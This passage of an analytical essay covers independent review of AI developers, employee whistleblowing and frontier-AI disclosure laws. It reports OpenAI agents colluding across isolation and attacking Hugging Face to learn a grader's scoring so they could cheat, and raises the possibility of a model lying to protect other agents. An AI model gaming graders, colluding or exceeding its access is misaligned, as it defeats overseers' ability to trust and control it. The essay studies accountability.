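Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. She conducted it with Hjalmar Wijk, also of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who doubts the value of safety cases. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how an automated grader would score their work, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible.

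OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July and gave them about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought. The team questioned how OpenAI had chosen these records. OpenAI invited them back twice in August and eventually provided about 1,300, which changed the team's understanding of what had happened. For instance, they had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a stage in the agents' plans, but it was the name of an agent.

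To test whether the records were complete, the team also picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the records covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the messages. Other investigators could copy this check, because it doesn't rely only on the company's assurance that it has handed everything over. The check is still limited because the messages also came from OpenAI.

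Readers got a long report with quotations, a description of the methods and a frank list of weaknesses. The team's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in public, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. It also did not publish the instructions it gave to its own AI assistants. Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the events is "about as good as mine", but that is too generous to readers, who saw less of the evidence.

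Those assistants are another weakness. Three people could not read more than a thousand enormous records in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents produced over a thousand pages of their own and made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The team saw no sign that the model had lied to protect the other agents, but could not rule it out.

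### Can a reviewer be independent?

A company that invites a reviewer can decline to invite them again. In a footnote to its August report, METR says it knew the report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

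Payment seems to be a smaller problem in METR's case. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the investigation, only free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, which the team used for the investigation itself. But the team could not have finished in the time available without free access and unusually high usage limits, and a company could offer less to an evaluator it disliked. One solution would be for all developers to pay into a common fund that they did not control.

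A more serious problem is that the company controls what a reviewer examines. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, and the agreed questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how badly the attack had compromised its systems, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR discloses these limits, but people who read only a newspaper headline about an "independent investigation" probably won't learn about them.

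A company that can choose its reviewers and hide unfavourable reviews can make even honest reviewers look much too positive. In the earlier example, approval from a reviewer who passes 80 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones raised the chance of a good plan from 30 to 77 percent. Now suppose the company secretly asks five such reviewers, who judge independently, and publishes only a favourable result. The chance that at least one of them approves is

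- for a good plan, 1 − 0.2⁵, or almost 100 percent;
- for a bad plan, 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

The published approval now raises the odds that the plan is good only about 2.4 times, to a probability of about 51 percent. The best protection is for reviewers to announce a review before anyone knows its result. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, at any point, that it was reviewing the reports. This made the veto less dangerous, because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

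### Reviewers inside the building

Many evaluators now want to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't learn by testing the model alone.

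Anthropic acted first, giving six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff may become their friends, which would make it harder to write that the company's evidence is inadequate. But evaluators who stay outside the company have a worse problem, because they see only what it sends them.

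Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators similar access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

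Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. This shows the main weakness of voluntary access, which is that a company can promise a lot in a difficult month and deliver less later, and the evaluators can't make it keep its promises. The best part of Apollo's agreement is that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI keeps something from the team, readers should at least learn that the gap exists.

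Even when a company allows access, a trustee or director has to use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August risk report but, Zvi noted, had not done so. METR later reviewed one part of the report anyway.

### Too few reviewers

METR appears in nearly all of these examples. It reviewed Anthropic's reports, investigated OpenAI's incident, put staff inside Anthropic, and signed one of the November agreements with OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A kind of risk that METR tends to miss may therefore go unnoticed across the whole industry.

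METR openly acknowledges that it did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of Anthropic's February report, and says it lacks expertise in such weapons. Yet a biological attack is the clearest way for AI to help kill millions of people. The filters on the contractor platforms were off throughout the March review and for part of the May one, but someone who heard that METR had reviewed the report might easily have assumed that it had checked the safeguards against a biological attack.

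The people who can do this work also tend to know each other. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI. People who move between reviewers and developers bring useful knowledge, but a reviewer who hopes to work for a company has a reason to soften criticism of it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would also help with the shortage, because a university group could rerun an experiment without spending a month inside the company.

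METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate, and Anthropic still invited METR into its offices five months later. This is good evidence that a reviewer can be critical and keep its access, but weaker evidence of what would happen after a more damaging review, since METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times.

### What employees can say

An outside reviewer can miss a fact by not knowing to ask for it. An employee who worked on a system may know that the company's public answer about it is false. Employees are therefore a valuable check, and a dishonest company has a strong reason to silence them.

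In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned, which could be most of what they owned. Even mentioning the agreement could violate it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against building AGI in secret, refused to sign.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision but should have, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then reported that Altman's signature was on documents that allowed the company to take back shares. He may have signed them without noticing the provision, because executives sign many long documents. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

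The agreement did harm even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares. People who didn't know about it might assume that former employees stayed silent because they had seen nothing alarming. The agreement could therefore protect a company with a bad plan, as a secrecy order could in the economists' models.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo and William Saunders signed it, and six others signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because those mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers from AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

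1. not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned money because of such criticism;
2. create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization;
3. let employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

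The fourth request is the hardest to accept. An employee may be wrong about the danger, or may reveal something that helps an attacker, and nobody can take a published secret back. The signatories partly met this objection by making publication the last resort. These risks make the second request more important, because an employee who can show the evidence to a trustworthy outsider will seldom need to publish it.

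Worries at OpenAI continued after the public criticism. That August, Fortune (2024) quoted Kokotajlo describing a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what it published. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

### The dismissals of October 2026

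On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
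|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | An investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information | Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests |
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI has not linked it to the dismissals | OpenAI told Korbak orally that it was the reason; talking to METR was Korbak's job |
| Balesni's work with other companies | No specific public explanation | It concerned keeping AI reasoning readable; senior people supported it, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
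| Wang's access to an executive's email | No specific public explanation | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked; Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Effect on other staff | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Former colleagues are now afraid to speak |

The researchers also deny leaking information about OpenAI's latest model to the press. They say they heard rumours about a memo to the board, but that nobody at OpenAI raised the matter with them.

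Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and that it considers their handling of information the reason. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a "breach of trust" without giving details. OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken.

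Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the researchers broke a rule, or whether that was why they lost their jobs. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule that a company usually ignores, and the company can then enforce it because the employee has become inconvenient. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies on outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation. This makes an honest misunderstanding more likely, and it also makes the claim of "clear policies" harder to accept without seeing them.

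OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss its former employees in public. It could still ask someone independent to check whether the three broke the rules in force at the time, and whether OpenAI kept other employees who did the same things. If the three agreed, that person could publish the findings. Until then, the public should not treat the dismissals as proof of retaliation or OpenAI's statement as proof of misconduct.

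Whoever is right, remaining staff who can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators might get them fired are safest having fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules for working with outside groups, as the letter asks. The researchers also worried that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI included METR among the evaluators it signed up in November.

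Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. The letter has no legal force, so for now whistleblowers depend mostly on the company's goodwill and whatever protection the law already gives them.

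### Four questions about any review

A reader who hears that somebody independent has checked a company's safety plan can learn a great deal by asking four questions.

1. **Who chose the reviewer?** Ask who chose the subject and the dates too, because a company can steer an honest reviewer away from its worst problem. A reviewer who announced the work at the start deserves more trust than one who appears only with good news.
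2. **What did they see?** A reviewer who can search the company's records will find more than one who receives a selection. Look for the parts of the plan that nobody examined, especially if they concern the deadliest dangers.
3. **What could they publish?** Removing a dangerous detail is reasonable, but a company that can block a whole review can hide a failure. The reviewer should at least be free to say that something important is missing.
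4. **What happened when they disagreed?** A good review lists its objections and says which ones the company answered, which led to changes and which remain. If it lists none, the reviewer probably didn't look very hard.

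## What the law requires developers to say

Companies chose to publish most of the plans and reports discussed so far, and chose who could check them. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish some of this information. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. All of them leave developers to write their own safety plans, and are stricter about deceptive statements than about withholding information.

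### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

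- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers both misuse and loss of control, but it sets no numerical threshold for "material". Brackwater's limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Neither the company nor its critics could tell from the statute whether that counts as material. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can easily find elsewhere.

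The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

### The plan a company must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

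The company decides what the plan contains. It must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but no official has to approve what it describes. For example, a company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by saying that it seldom uses them.

The company can also change the plan, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose Brackwater's framework forbids it to release a model if testers can beat the filter more than once in 1,000 attempts. It could drop that rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the new framework four weeks later. Anything it published on Tuesday must not mislead people about the change, but the law requires no advance warning.

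When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Brackwater has decided to hold its model back until it fixes the filter. Because the duty begins at release, the company would not yet have to tell anyone that testers got past it 6 times in 100.

For models that only the company uses, the report is a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. The company must send it to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The office has to keep these summaries confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through the state's public records law.

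### Explained silence and forbidden deception

SB 53 lets a developer remove passages from the documents it must publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. Avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit is not a permitted reason. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving away what it is protecting, and must keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require the other two steps of a defensible redaction, which are showing the full text to someone independent and setting a date for review.

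The rule on deception covers any statement, not just the required documents. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework.

The rule would match the ethics of refusing and misleading for most of Brackwater's possible replies to the journalist. "Nobody has ever got past our filter" is illegal because it is false. "Our filter stopped every one of the 500 dangerous requests in the standard test" is true but misleading, so it is probably illegal too. "We will not discuss our safeguards against biological misuse" is legal. The one exception is "Safety is at the heart of our work", which is an evasion but is probably too vague for a court to call materially misleading. A developer can therefore dodge a question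 lawfully by saying nothing definite.

The ban also exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exception late in the bill's progress, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For example, Anthropic apparently believed the low risk rating for biological weapons in its February 2026 risk report, although its filters were off on its contractor platforms. Good faith alone would not meet the test, so a court would also have to ask whether a reasonable company would have checked that the filters were on.

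SB 53 bans all frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but provides fines only for large ones. A start-up with a dangerous model and $100 million in revenue would break the law by lying about the danger, but would face no fine under SB 53.

### Incidents and employees

A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

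1. someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
3. people lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the fourth description, which is debatable. Anthropic's missing filters would not fit any of the four descriptions, since as far as anyone knows nobody used the gap to hurt people. But the filters were off for eleven months, and a regulator would want to hear about such a gap before anyone used it to cause harm. The same Assembly analysis shows that late amendments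 narrowed some of the reportable incidents to cases of actual harm.

The office doesn't publish the reports it receives. From January 2027 it will produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which developers had them.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. If an employee shows that reporting this contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

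These provisions give employees some of what the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked for. They don't include a right to go to the press, and the list of people employees may safely tell doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would get little help from these provisions for talking to METR or other companies, although California's general whistleblower law might still apply.

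### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 word for word, including its definition of catastrophic risk, ban on misleading statements and redaction rule. It is slightly stricter about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

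Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large AI developers, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to do so. The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

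| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Framework; risk summary with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with the risk |
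| What only officials get | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | The same | The same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes |
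| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |

The American laws give the public more information than the European rules do, but the European rules give more to the regulator. European officials can see a developer's full safety argument, of which the public may see only a summary. The EU also fines companies that give its officials incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, so leaving out an awkward fact is riskier for a developer in such an answer than in a press interview.

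For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest American fine for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.002 percent of revenue, while a fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion. No large developer would change a release date to save $1 million, though fines for several violations could add up and publicity might hurt more than the fine.

The American laws were weakened before they passed. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030, and amendments raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly's analysis gives an earlier maximum fine of $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's fines fell from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

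### What an Illinois auditor can see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, but the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying.

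The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework, the ban on misleading statements and the rule on redactions. An auditor should therefore check whether the company has deceived the public and whether its reasons for redacting passages were legitimate. No other American law assigns these checks to an independent person.

But the audit tests whether the company complied with the act, not whether its models are safe. Brackwater could pass by writing a weak plan and following it. It would also choose the auditor and redact the audit report before publishing it. The state agency and the Attorney General would receive the same redacted version. The audit provisions give officials no clear right to read what the company removed, even if they suspect it was important.

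Other governments are considering stronger arrangements. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing would prevent a company from hiring an auditor that the government had rejected. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

### The first disputes

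The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

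OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the ability, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

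OpenAI's staff may have intended this reading all along. But the public could read only what the company had published, and OpenAI did not explain its reading until the safety report for the disputed model. A company that interprets its own rule when it releases a model is in almost the same position as one that rewrites the rule.

When Nolan asked the Attorney General's office about the case, it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. That is a sensible general policy for a prosecutor, but it means the public can't tell a company that officials have cleared from one they have never looked at. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The accusation against OpenAI did come from a watchdog reading public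 documents.

The dispute also shows that SB 53 gives developers a perverse incentive to be vague, because it punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. A developer that promises to stop if testers beat its filter more than once in 1,000 attempts is far easier to catch breaking its word than one that promises "appropriate safeguards". Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, pointed out that the law demands little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring numerical limits, which would also make the published plans easier to test.

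The European Commission's AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by their models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and Euronews reported that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

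The main legal difficulty is that both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that come from *developing* them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far. If those lawyers are right, European law regulates AI systems least at the stage when they are most likely to behave in ways their developers don't expect.

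### What investors can demand

American securities law has dealt with evasive companies for much longer. Rule 10b-5 forbids fraud in connection with buying or selling shares, and the Supreme Court has explained in two decisions how the rule applies to silence.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer called Basic falsely denied three times in public that it was in merger talks. It then announced a merger, and shareholders who had sold cheaply in the meantime sued. The Court held that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading", and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. The law therefore allowed Basic to refuse to discuss the talks but not to falsely deny them.

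The Court also noted that "no comment", like a Glomar response, amounts to an admission if a company says it only when the rumours are true. It left companies to work out their own policies.

The court also held that whether merger talks are material to investors depends on how probable the merger is and how large its effect would be. By the same reasoning, a developer can't treat a catastrophe as immaterial just because it is improbable.

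In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a company that stored heavy fuel oil did not tell investors about a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, which threatened its business. The Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" does not break the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even where another rule required the company to disclose the information. A half-truth does break it, and the Court illustrated the difference by comparing a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

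If Brackwater were selling shares, it could therefore stay silent about its filter in an interview. But it could not boast about the 500 blocked requests and leave out the successful attacks if investors would care about them. It would have less freedom in the document it files to register the shares, which must describe the main risks of the investment. The Court pointed out in *Macquarie* that another law makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of that document altogether.

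Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had taken a step towards such a sale by confidentially submitting a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The public cannot read about the company's risks in a confidential draft, but according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish the registration statement and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

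Before Anthropic's official wording was available, journalists tried to imagine it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* invented a warning that the company's products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The State of AI, a news site, thought that a system designed to warn people about losing money was poorly suited to describing extinction, and expected Anthropic to translate the danger into more ordinary business risks. If the company played down the danger, though, investors could compare its filing with public statements by Evan Hubinger, one of its senior safety researchers.

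A translation of that kind would be accurate but incomplete. An attack that killed a thousand people, though far short of extinction, could ruin a developer through lawsuits and bans, so investors have ordinary reasons to care. But securities law protects people as investors, and a risk that falls mostly on strangers may not affect the share price if the company will never have to pay for it. The people in Häggström's taxi still need to know about that risk.

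### What the government keeps to itself

American officials already learn things about new models that the public does not. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, including Mythos 5 (Faegre Drinker, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

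Officials may have good reasons to hide what they found in a particular model. They have much weaker reasons to hide which tests they run, what result would make them object, and who decides, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing these things. Without this information, the public can't tell whether a model on sale passed a demanding test or was never properly examined, and a company can't show that officials treated it the same as its rivals.

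Federal secrecy can also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract barred a company from revealing something that California requires it to publish, the contract would probably take precedence, and readers might never learn why the information was missing.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

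Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a federal law that would go well beyond disclosure. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, let outsiders test their models and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

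This would create the kind of forum Bovens described, with the power to question a developer in advance and to stop it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the industry would shape regulation to suit itself.

OpenAI has met the same suspicion. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California in August 2026 to extend it so that companies would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. This would help close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He thought that the cost could create a "moat" around established developers, but added that the protections may still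 be needed. OpenAI had itself argued a year earlier that large firms can absorb such costs and young ones often cannot.

The charge of regulatory capture deserves to be taken seriously, but it applies to some rules more than others. A duty to publish bad test results does little to keep competitors out, especially when companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt. A power to block training is more dangerous, because leading companies could lobby officials to use it against their rivals. Amodei's waiting period would hurt the leading developer most if it alone had to wait, but would help preserve its lead if everyone did. Lawmakers can test for capture by asking whether a rule forces its backers to reveal or give up something they would rather not. They can also make the regulator publish its reasons each time it blocks or approves a model, which would expose favouritism.

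### What a developer can still leave unsaid

Under the laws in force or due by 2028, a large developer could lawfully keep all of this from the public:

- how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and how high a risk it would accept;
- how it plans to control models much more capable than today's, or that it has no such plan;
- what it has learned about a dangerous model that it uses internally but hasn't released;
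- a safeguard that failed for months without hurting anyone;
- which result, if any, would make it stop training;
- why its leaders think they are entitled to impose the risk at all.

A company's framework or release report may cover some of these subjects, and officials may learn about others. But none of the laws requires a developer to answer a question from a member of the public. If the journalist asked Brackwater how it will keep its unreleased model from helping a mass murderer, a spokesperson could still legally answer, "We don't comment on models that we haven't released," and the journalist would not hear about the six successful attacks.
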